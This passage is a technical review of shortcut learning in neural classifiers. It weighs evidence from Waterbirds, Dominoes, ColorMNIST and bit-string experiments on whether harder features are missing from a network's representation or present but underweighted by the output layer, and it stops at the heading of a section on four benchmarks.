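# Are harder features missing from a network's representation, or present and unused?

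## Features, representations and the output layer

Neural network classifiers learn from labelled examples, which often offer more than one way to get the label right. In bird photographs, ducks and gulls mostly appear in front of water and woodpeckers in front of trees. A network can therefore separate waterbirds from landbirds by the bird or by the background, and many networks rely largely on the background. Such a network does well on most photographs but fails on a duck in a forest. This problem is usually called shortcut learning or reliance on spurious correlations, and it also occurs in other tasks. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, mention chest X-ray classifiers that use hospital-specific metal tokens instead of symptoms, and text classifiers that judge how two sentences relate from the words they share.

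A network that mislabels the duck may have computed nothing that separates ducks from woodpeckers. It may also have computed a distinguishing feature only weakly, or computed one well but given it little weight in the final decision. The output looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Adjusting the final step of the computation can correct a network that has the information but underweights it, but can't help one that lacks the information.

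### The extractor and the output layer

Izmailov and colleagues write a classifier *m* as two functions applied in turn:

*m*(*x*) = *h*(*e*(*x*))

The extractor *e* comprises every layer except the last. It maps an input *x* to a list of numbers, the activations of the penultimate layer, and this list is the *representation*. In ResNet-50, the image network that most of the bird experiments use, the list has 2,048 entries. The *output layer* *h* is a single linear layer: it multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and so produces a score for each class. With two classes one score is enough,

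*s* = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b*,

where a positive *s* means "waterbird" and a negative *s* means "landbird".

An error on the duck in the forest can come from either *e* or *h*. If *e* gives the photograph of the duck the same representation as a photograph of a woodpecker in the same forest, every *h* gives them the same score and mislabels one of them, so the fault lies in *e*. If instead *e* places waterbirds on one side of a flat boundary and landbirds on the other, some choice of *w* and *b* labels both photographs correctly, and the fault lies in the *h* that training produced. In a third case, *e* separates the two kinds of bird, but only by a curved or broken boundary. No linear output layer can use such a boundary, although a more flexible classifier might.

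### Waterbirds and Dominoes

Much of the evidence comes from two artificial datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

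The bird is the *core feature* of Waterbirds, the property that defines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. The background is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. A *group* consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Its 4,795 training images are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which the correlation does not hold.

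In the original paper, Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, but several later papers assign the counts to the wrong groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same assignment in its table. The proportions don't reveal the error, because 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background under either assignment.

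Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. This gives experimenters enough minority images for a reliable measurement, as well as held-out images in which the background doesn't predict the bird. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

Each image in the second dataset, from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), is a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked above a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appears above a car, and a one always appears above a truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each half predicts the label perfectly on its own, so nothing in the training data marks either half as the core feature.

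Kirichenko and colleagues, who use the name Dominoes, explicitly set the label by the bottom half. The top digit agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. Depending on the version, the bottom half shows a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Their validation and test sets contain the four combinations of top and bottom in equal numbers. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses a ten-class version that pairs each digit with one CIFAR-10 class during training.

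Experimenters usually start Waterbirds training from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues started their Dominoes networks from random weights. A difference between results on the two datasets may therefore come from the starting weights as much as from the features.

### Predictivity, availability and ordinary training

*Predictivity* is how often a feature agrees with the label in the training data. In Waterbirds, the bird has a predictivity of 100% because it defines the label. The background has a predictivity of 95% because it agrees with the label in 4,555 of the 4,795 images.

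*Availability* is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input, regardless of how predictive the feature is. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the distinction between availability and predictivity, and varied availability in two ways. Amplification makes a feature larger or repeats it; in an image, an object that covers more pixels is more available. Nesting passes the feature through a stack of random nonlinear layers before it enters the input, so the network has to undo them. The more available of two predictive features is the *easier* one, and the other is the *harder* one. In Dominoes, the digit is the easier feature and the photograph below it is the harder one.

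The easier feature is not always the more predictive one. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is simple to use and works on nearly every photograph except those of polar bears, while shape requires a more complex decision boundary but works almost perfectly. Ease and predictiveness can be hard to measure separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly a shortcut correlates with the label and found that its measure of the shortcut's availability rose with the correlation. Such a measure depends on the training set as well as the feature.

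Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the *n* training examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is large when the network scores the correct label low. Each image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in the Waterbirds average. *Worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, brings out what the average hides. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy 60.0%. (They weight the average by the group sizes of the training set, so the balanced test set does not pull it down.)

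The same network labelled every training image correctly, including those from minority groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in large models and informally describes it as memorizing, meaning that the model fits the minority images through patterns that do not carry over to new ones. Perfect training accuracy on ducks in forests is therefore poor evidence that a network can recognize ducks.

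### Probes and decodability

Researchers test what a representation contains with a *probe*, or decoder, which is a small classifier trained to predict one feature from a network's activations. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. To probe a bird network, researchers fix all its weights, run a set of images through *e*, and train the probe to predict the kind of bird from the resulting representations. The feature's *decodability* is the probe's accuracy on new images. If the probe names the right kind of bird on 90% of new images, half of which show waterbirds, the decodability is 90% against a chance level of 50%.

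The images used to fit this probe should show each type of bird equally often on each background. Otherwise the probe can predict the bird from the background, and its accuracy will be weak evidence that the representation encodes the bird itself.

A linear probe has the same form as the output layer *h*, so a probe that classifies the bird accurately from the representation could replace *h*. Izmailov and colleagues measure the quality of a representation by replacing *h* with a new linear classifier, fitted on held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and recording the new classifier's worst-group accuracy.

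### A small case with numbers

Suppose the representation has only two entries, (easy, hard). The easy entry is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The hard entry is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The output layer has weights (2, 0.3) and no constant. A waterbird on land has the representation (−1, +1), and its score is

2 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −1.7,

which means "landbird" and is wrong. With the weights (0, 1) the score becomes +1, which is right. The table gives the scores for all four groups, with the Waterbirds counts.

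| Group | Training images | (easy, hard) | Score, weights (2, 0.3) | Score, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | (−1, −1) | −2.3 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | (+1, −1) | +1.7 (wrong) | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | (−1, +1) | −1.7 (wrong) | +1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | (+1, +1) | +2.3 | +1 |

The weights (2, 0.3) give 95% accuracy on average and 0% in each minority group. The errors come from these weights, not the extractor, since a probe would decode the bird perfectly from the second entry. *Neglect* means that a feature is decodable but has little influence on the output. The weights here are assumed for the example. If the output layer were trained on these four groups without a penalty, the direction of its weights would eventually approach (0, 1), because the hard entry alone fits every image.

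If the extractor stores the hard feature at one tenth of its scale, as ±0.1, the weights (0, 1) still give the waterbird on land the right sign, but its score is only 0.1. Restoring the score to 1 requires a weight of 10. Training commonly adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights, so raising this weight from 1 to 10 raises its penalty from λ to 100λ. How much that matters depends on λ. At λ = 0.0001, which Sagawa and colleagues give as the default for ResNet-50, the penalty is 0.01. At λ = 1.0, the strong setting they tried on Waterbirds, it is 100. For comparison, the standard logistic loss on an image with a score of zero is about 0.69.

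Faintness does more harm when the training set has no minority images, as in the 100% version of Dominoes. Both entries then predict every training label. If both entries have full scale, the smallest weights that give each training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side are (0.5, 0.5). If the hard entry has a tenth of the scale, the weights are about (0.99, 0.099), and the hard feature supplies only 0.01 of the score of 1. A waterbird on land would then score −0.98 and be misclassified.

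A probe may miss the difference between a faint feature and a strong one. Without noise, the sign of an entry that is ±0.1 is as easy to read as the sign of one that is ±1. Kirichenko and colleagues also rescale every entry to the same spread before they fit a new output layer, which would remove the difference in this example. But if the entry also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, its sign is almost always right when the feature is ±1 and right only 69% of the time when it is ±0.1.

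In the final case, the hard feature is missing, so its entry is always 0. Waterbirds and landbirds on land now share the representation (−1, 0), and those on water share (+1, 0). Whatever its weights and constant, the output layer gives both kinds of bird the same score on a given background. If the four groups are of equal size, no output layer can exceed 50% accuracy, and each one misclassifies every bird in at least one group. Doing better requires changing the extractor or its input.

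In a real representation, a feature may be spread over many of the 2,048 entries instead of having one to itself. Adding up the features' contributions still describes Waterbirds fairly well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a trained network's score for a whole test image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Results differ on which of the three cases is typical. Hermann and Lampinen found predictive features that training had made less decodable, while Kirichenko and colleagues found core features that a new output layer could often decode with high accuracy.

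## The view that harder features are suppressed in the representation

One explanation for shortcut learning is that the feature extractor suppresses harder features. On this view, training on data with an easy feature leaves the harder feature difficult or impossible to decode from the representation, so a new output layer could make little use of it. The main evidence comes from experiments that Hermann and Lampinen published in 2020. They created images and bit strings so that they could set exactly how well each feature predicted the label, and they probed their networks before and after training.

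Probe accuracy after training has to be compared with accuracy on the untrained network. If a probe decodes a feature with 40% accuracy after training, training may have raised or lowered that figure. A feature is *suppressed* if its accuracy falls below the untrained level, though it may still be well above chance. It is *erased* only if no probe can decode it above chance. A feature can also be undecodable after training without having been suppressed, because it was already undecodable in the untrained network.

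### Decoding from untrained networks

Hermann and Lampinen used two sets of images. Each image in the Navon set shows a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each image in the Trifeature set shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They held back three values of each feature for validation, so a colour classifier, for example, had to classify the colours of shapes that were not in its training data. That left 23 letters in the Navon tasks and seven values of each feature in the Trifeature tasks, so chance accuracy was 4.3% and 14.3% respectively.

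They tested ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network that ends in three fully connected layers. In AlexNet they probed the last convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers, the second of which is the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50 they probed just before and just after the averaging step that produces the penultimate activations. All the image probes were linear and were fitted on images with uncorrelated features.

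Even with random weights, both networks made the features decodable well above chance. On Trifeature images, colour was the most decodable feature in both networks, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On Navon images, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer decoded both shape and texture with over 60% accuracy. For ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before the averaging step and slightly lower after it. Decodability fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, although the Navon features were still decodable above chance in the penultimate layer.

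An untrained network therefore already has a ranking of features. Hermann and Lampinen suggested that this ranking might predict how well the network retains a feature when it is trained on something else.

### What training does to the other features

They then trained each network to classify one feature, the target, while the other features were uncorrelated with the label. The target became more decodable than in the untrained network, unless its decodability was already at the ceiling. The other features generally became less decodable but stayed above chance. This happened in both architectures.

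A classifier can drop a feature unrelated to the label without predicting the label any less well, so this result shows only that training can lower a feature's decodability. In the next experiment, the target feature still predicted the label perfectly, but the second feature could also be informative. It matched the label with a probability ranging from 0.1, which means no correlation when there are ten values, to 0.9. At 0.5, for instance, half of the triangles might be red and the rest other colours.

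The second feature's suppression was roughly constant over most of the range of its correlation with the target, although Hermann and Lampinen had expected the feature to become more decodable as the correlation rose. It became slightly more decodable than in the untrained network only at a correlation of 0.9. So a feature that went with the label half of the time was suppressed about as much as an irrelevant one. The target alone was enough to fit every training label, so the second feature could not improve training accuracy.

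### Two features that both predict the label perfectly

When the matching probability is 1, as in the 100% version of Dominoes, either feature is enough to classify every training image. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on 4,900 images in which shape and colour each determined the label, and on another set in which shape and texture each did.

One feature of each pair was always far more decodable than the other. When AlexNet was trained on shape and colour, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly, and shape considerably less well. When it was trained on shape and texture, shape was much more decodable than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50.

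In some of these networks, the losing feature also became less decodable than it was in the untrained network. In AlexNet, this happened to shape in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer when shape competed with colour, and to texture in the last convolutional layer when texture competed with shape. In ResNet-50, it happened to shape after the averaging step when shape competed with colour. These drops are the most direct evidence for the suppression view, because the losing feature would have been enough for the whole task.

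The evidence for suppression is narrower in the penultimate layer. In AlexNet, decodability fell below its untrained level one or two layers earlier. Untrained decodability was already lower by the penultimate layer, which left less room for a fall. Only the ResNet-50 result, in which shape competed with colour, shows a perfectly predictive feature, shape, becoming less decodable than in the untrained network in the penultimate layer itself.

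In both pairs, the trained networks favored the feature that had been more decodable before training. This fits the idea that the initial ranking determines which feature is favored, but with only two pairs, an unrelated rule would match both results by chance one time in four. The agreement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 strengthens the evidence somewhat, although both are convolutional networks trained on the same images.

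### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In the image experiments, at least one feature perfectly predicted the label, so using another could not improve the network's accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen removed this condition in a task with 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature, the XOR (or parity) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one of the two bits doesn't help predict the XOR, and no single linear layer can compute it.

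To make each example, they chose a label and set each feature's value by independently flipping the label with a fixed probability. They then filled each half of the string with random bits that gave the corresponding feature value. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

Suppose the easy feature has a predictivity of 80% and the hard feature 90%. Their errors are independent, so they disagree on 26% of examples. Only the hard feature is right on 18% of all examples, and only the easy feature is right on 8%. The best rule is therefore to always follow the hard feature, which gives 90% accuracy, while a network that uses only the easy feature gets 80%.

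The network had five layers, with hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and was trained on 256 examples. To measure how much it relied on each feature, the experimenters tested it on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. They ran each condition five times.

When the easy feature was a weak predictor, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network came to rely on it more. At a predictivity of 0.8, it already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one, even though the hard feature was still the better predictor. The network could learn XOR from 256 examples when the easy feature was weak, so the size of the training set alone doesn't explain the switch.

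The probes on the last hidden layer showed a similar pattern. They decoded the easy feature fairly accurately even when it had no relation to the label, but they decoded the hard feature reliably only in networks whose outputs depended on it. If the other networks had merely neglected the hard feature, the probes would have decoded it reliably in them too. In this task, retraining the output layer of a network that relied on the easy feature would have recovered little of the XOR.

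Hermann and Lampinen also fitted nonlinear probes, with a hidden layer of 64 units, on 2,048 examples, in case the network stored the XOR in a form that a linear probe misses. These probes did slightly better than linear probes fitted on the same examples, mainly when the easy feature's predictivity was moderately high. Their accuracy on the hard feature also dropped steeply as the easy feature became more predictive. Nonlinear storage of the XOR therefore does not by itself explain the result, though a probe of this size may not be a fair test.

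The raw material for the XOR did survive in part. A probe could recover the value of a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the string whose feature was not predictive. Being able to read the bits this well doesn't make their combination easy to read. If a probe recovers each of the two relevant bits with 80% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it gets the XOR right when both readings are right or both are wrong:

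0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

So two fairly readable bits can give a poor reading of the feature they define.

Hermann and Lampinen describe the hard feature in this task as suppressed by the easy one, but their measurements don't quite show suppression as defined here. They tracked decodability over training with an easy feature of predictivity 0.65. Before training, a probe decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR only at chance, so the XOR's decodability could not fall any further. When the easy feature dominated, training had apparently failed to create a representation of the XOR, whereas ResNet-50 lost shape information.

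The same run also shows a partial loss of the easy feature. The network learned this feature first, and its decodability jumped early. Its decodability then declined, though not to chance, as the network learned the harder but more reliable XOR. So a harder feature can also partly suppress an easy one, if the harder one is predictive enough for the network to learn it.

### Networks whose outputs ignore the harder feature

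In the same year, Shah and colleagues reported a result that looked even more extreme. Their synthetic data consist of coordinates that vary in difficulty. On a linear coordinate, one class lies on each side of zero. On a *k*-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in *k* bands, so separating them takes *k* − 1 cuts instead of one. One dataset has a single linear coordinate and many 5-slab coordinates, and another has a single 5-slab coordinate and many 7-slab ones. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly.

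After training, Shah and colleagues replaced the values of some coordinates with values drawn at random from the data, which broke those coordinates' link to the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Separation fell to 0.5 when they randomized the simplest coordinate. Randomizing all the others left it at 1.0 and barely changed the scores themselves. A network 2,000 units wide behaved this way even when the data had 249 complex coordinates and only one simple one. When they removed the simple coordinate from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

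Their original version of Dominoes, which placed a zero or a one above a car or a truck, gave the same result in four image networks, including ResNet-50. The networks could no longer classify the images when the digit was randomized, but randomizing the vehicle had essentially no effect on their scores. The vehicles were not too hard to learn, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, classified cars and trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone.

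The pattern persisted when the simple feature was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues replaced the linear coordinate with a noisy one that allows at most 95% accuracy, alongside 7-slab coordinates that allow 100%. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy and depended only on the noisy coordinate. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had also fitted many of the noisy training examples, but in a way that did not generalize.

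All of these tests measure outputs, so they show that the scores do not depend on the harder feature, but not whether the representation contains it. In the earlier two-entry example, a network with output weights (1, 0) would appear invariant to the harder feature in every one of these randomization tests, even though its hard entry still encodes that feature. Only a probe can distinguish this network from one that never detected the vehicle, and Kirichenko and colleagues later ran such probes on Dominoes.

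Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about the hidden-layer weights of a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. With *k* hidden units and *d* inputs, each unit's weight on the linear coordinate reaches about 2/√*k*, while its weight on the slab coordinate stays close to its small initial value. The ratio between the two grows roughly as √*d*. The output weights are fixed in this model, so changes in the output layer can't explain the result. But because the slab weight barely changes, the theorem describes a feature that training fails to strengthen, not one that it removes.

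### Suppressed features are usually not erased

Hermann and Lampinen conclude that unused features "are not completely compressed away" and that in many cases a probe can still partly decode them. In their experiments, irrelevant shapes, textures and colours could be decoded above chance after training, and single bits stayed readable when their XOR did not. The XOR itself came closest to being erased, in networks with a highly predictive easy feature.

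A second method in the same paper shows how a feature can be usable but hard to notice. Representational similarity analysis measures how different a network's activations are for each pair of inputs in a set. If these differences are similar in two networks, the networks arrange the inputs in a similar way. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy feature and the XOR, through separate outputs. Its representation still closely resembled that of a network trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature. An experimenter who looked only at the overall arrangement could conclude that the hard feature was missing.

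The same analysis on Trifeature images suggests that training substantially reorganizes a representation. Networks trained on different features resembled each other less than they resembled untrained networks. Even two networks trained on the same feature could differ a good deal. The average correlation between two networks trained on texture was 0.41, compared with 0.62 between two trained on shape or two untrained networks.

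Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, followed up the result on networks with several outputs. They trained a network on 32-bit inputs with separate outputs for an easy feature (the value of one bit) and a hard feature (the parity of four other bits), so the two were not alternative ways to predict a single label. The network reached perfect test accuracy on both, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the penultimate layer's activations across inputs.

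Lampinen and colleagues looked for the hard feature by keeping only the few directions in which the activations varied most. With two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. They also shifted the activations along each feature's own direction, which flipped the network's outputs for that feature without changing its outputs for the other. The hard feature required a smaller shift. It was intact and in use, but it occupied a small part of the representation.

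Parity of four bits is harder than the XOR of two, yet it formed completely once the network was trained to output it. An easy feature therefore does not by itself prevent a hard one from forming, which affects how the 2020 results should be interpreted. In the 2020 bit-string task, the network was trained to output only one label, which the easy feature largely predicted. The two studies differ in other ways too. For example, Lampinen and colleagues deliberately trained on enough data, and for long enough, to reach high accuracy on every feature.

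Their image experiments also show exceptions to the ranking of colour over shape. When networks had to output the colour, shape and texture of a single object, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they still learned colour fastest. With three objects in the image and simpler labels, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The order in which a network learns features therefore does not reliably predict how strongly it ends up representing them.

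### Extensions to standard image datasets and to theory

The 2020 experiments used artificial images and bit strings, and their networks started from random weights. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) asked how much accuracy the extractor loses on more familiar datasets when networks start from ImageNet pretraining. They used Waterbirds, CelebA face images with hair colour tied to gender, and CIFAR-10 photographs with a digit blended into one corner as a watermark.

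They first trained one network on clean data, in which the spurious feature did not predict the label, and a second on skewed data. For the stronger skew, they replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with versions in which the spurious feature matched the label. The second network made more errors on clean test images. To find out which part of it was responsible, they trained another output layer on clean data, on top of the extractor that was learning from skewed data. They attributed any extra error that remained with this clean output layer to the extractor, and called it core feature forgetting.

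The table gives their results for Waterbirds with the stronger skew.

| Network | Error after clean training | Error after skewed training | Share of the increase left with a clean output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 19.9% | 31% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 33% |
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 10.9% | 20% |

In ResNet-18, skewed training added about 16 percentage points of error, and about 5 of those points remained after the output layer had learned from clean data. Across all three datasets and four architectures, with the stronger skew and the same optimizer, the output layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the added error. Most of the rest came from the block of layers just before it. In DeiT-Ti on the watermarked photographs, the output layer's share fell from 81% to 64% with the weaker skew, so the extractor's share rose.

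These figures partly support the suppression view. The extractor does become worse at supplying the core feature, even when it starts from pretrained weights, but most of the damage in these experiments was in the output layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared against a network trained on clean data, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 experiments compared against an untrained network. An extractor can therefore do worse than its cleanly trained counterpart and still make the bird more decodable than it was before training. "Forgetting" here need not mean that the network once had the feature and lost it.

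LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a task closely related to the bit-string task, using a network with one hidden layer that trains on a steady supply of new examples. The label is exactly the XOR of two bits, and a third bit agrees with the label in all but a small fraction λ of examples. They proved that if λ shrinks fast enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and 0% on the rest. This holds even when the network sees about as many examples as it would need to learn the XOR if the third bit carried no information. The hidden units' weights grow quickly in the direction of the third bit, while their XOR component stays small.

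In this theorem, unlike the one by Shah and colleagues, both layers are trained. The harder feature also has a predictivity of 100%, compared with 90% in the 2020 task. But the theorem requires a correlation so strong that examples which break it become vanishingly rare. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests instead that the network eventually learns the XOR in a separate set of hidden units while keeping the spurious feature.

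## The view that harder features are learned but left unused by the output layer

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues argued that ordinary training usually produces a good representation of the core feature, and that the problem lies mainly in the output layer's weights. If so, replacing only the output layer should fix most of it. They tested this with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which fits a new output layer to held-out data in which every group is equally common.

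### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, with no correction for groups.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze the extractor.
3. Run held-out examples, usually the validation set, through the extractor and record their representations. Shift and rescale each entry so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. Draw a group-balanced subset: keep every example from the smallest group and pick the same number at random from each of the others.
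5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this subset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, labels *y* = ±1 and standardized representations *z*, step 5 looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimize

Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ| + *C* Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w* · *z*ᵢ + *b*))).

The first sum is the L1 penalty, which drives many of the weights to exactly zero. The second is the classification loss, and *C* sets how much it counts relative to the penalty. To choose *C*, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression with each of seven values on half of the validation data and kept the value that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the regression on the whole validation set.

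The penalty matters because the balanced subsets are small. On Waterbirds they hold about 500 images, while the representation has 2,048 entries, so a regression without a penalty can fit patterns that occur in the sample only by chance. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging regressions helped most on CelebA, where a single regression reached 85% and an average of three reached 88.6%. The averaged weights still form a single linear layer, whose score is the mean of the separate scores.

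DFR leaves the representation unchanged, so high worst-group accuracy afterwards shows that the core feature could already be decoded from it with a linear layer. Low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret, because the held-out set may have been too small to find the right weights. Unlike ERM, DFR also needs held-out examples with group labels.

### Waterbirds with the background removed

The first piece of evidence comes from networks that keep their original output layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained another network on birds against plain grey. They tested every network on ordinary images and on the same birds against grey. In a second set of runs, they reversed the task so that the background defined the label and the bird was the spurious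 feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Bird task, ordinary images | Bird task, background removed | Background task, ordinary images | Background task, bird removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94% | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| Core feature alone | 75.2% | 95.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

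The network trained at 100% saw no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water during this training. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images, but it reached 94% on birds against grey, only 1.5 points below the network trained on such images. Both figures come from the same extractor and output layer. The output layer must therefore have given the bird some weight in the right direction, but not enough to overcome a misleading background.

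The reversed task gave nearly the same pattern, with 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% with the bird removed. A general preference for backgrounds can't explain this, because in this task the birds misled the networks.

In the last row of the table, the network trained on grey images could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was only 75.2%. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently cause errors without any learned correlation. A bird against grey is easier to classify than a duck in a forest, so the 94% does not measure how well an output layer could classify the duck. The DFR results on ordinary images are the better guide to that.

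*Logit additivity* helps explain how the same network did so badly on the first test and so well on the second. Kirichenko and colleagues use this term for the pattern described earlier, in which the scores for bird and background roughly add up to the score for the whole image. (A logit is a class score before it is converted into a probability.) The network seemed to process bird and background almost independently and add the results in the output layer.

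In the earlier two-entry example, removing the forest changes the duck's score from −1.7 (wrong) to +0.3 (right). The real network still got 38.4% of its worst group right, while the example gets none right, presumably because the contributions of bird and background vary across real images.

All of these networks started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may have supplied much of their information about birds. If it did, the experiment shows that training on Waterbirds preserved the core feature, but gives less evidence about whether such training could create it.

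### Dominoes and ColorMNIST

Shah and colleagues had measured only outputs on the Dominoes dataset, so Kirichenko and colleagues probed the representations of ResNet-20 networks trained on it from random weights. They did this at correlations of 95%, 99% and 100% between the digit and the label.

At 100%, they reproduced the earlier failure, in which the networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. At 95% and 99%, the networks had already learned the core feature well enough to do much better, especially when the experimenters blacked out the digit.

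Blacking out the top half does not reliably remove the digit's influence, however, because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero, and a network may treat an empty top half as a one. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also fitted a logistic regression to the networks' representations of the balanced held-out images. They compared its worst-group accuracy with that of a network trained and tested on images without the digit, which they took as the best attainable accuracy.

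At 95% and 99%, the regression came close to this ceiling in all three versions of the dataset. At 100%, it still did well in the versions where the bottom half showed a seven or a nine, or a coat or a dress. Its worst-group accuracy on the sevens and nines was 99%, compared with 0% for the network's own outputs.

The exception was cars and trucks at 100%. When the digit was a perfect cue and the other half was a colour photograph, the representation held little usable information about the photograph. The new classifier did about as well as a control classifier fitted to a network trained only on the digits. The control reached 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. It also roughly matched the result for coats and dresses at 100%, so that result is weak evidence that training on the clothes taught the network anything about them.

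Kirichenko and colleagues found a more gradual loss on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The digits are paired into five classes: zero and one, two and three, and so on. Each class has its own colour, and a training image has its class's colour with a set probability. The held-out and test images have random colours. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a small convolutional network.

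| Share of training images in the class's colour | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When 99.5% of training images had the right colour for their class, the ERM network misclassified every test image in its worst group. A new output layer raised accuracy on that group to 80.4%. When every training image had the right colour, a new output layer still reached 77.3%. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%, so the representation held a good deal of information about the digits.

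The table also shows that the extractor lost some information about the digit. A network trained without the correlation reaches 94.5%, which is 14 points more than DFR recovers at a correlation of 0.995 and 17 more than at 1.0. A shortage of held-out images can't easily explain the gap, because the same kind of held-out set was enough to reach 93.8% at a correlation of 0.8. The loss in the extractor grew as the colour became a better predictor, but the output layer still accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

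Kirichenko and colleagues did not probe untrained versions of these networks, so their figures can't show whether training made the core feature easier or harder to decode.

### Results on four benchmarks

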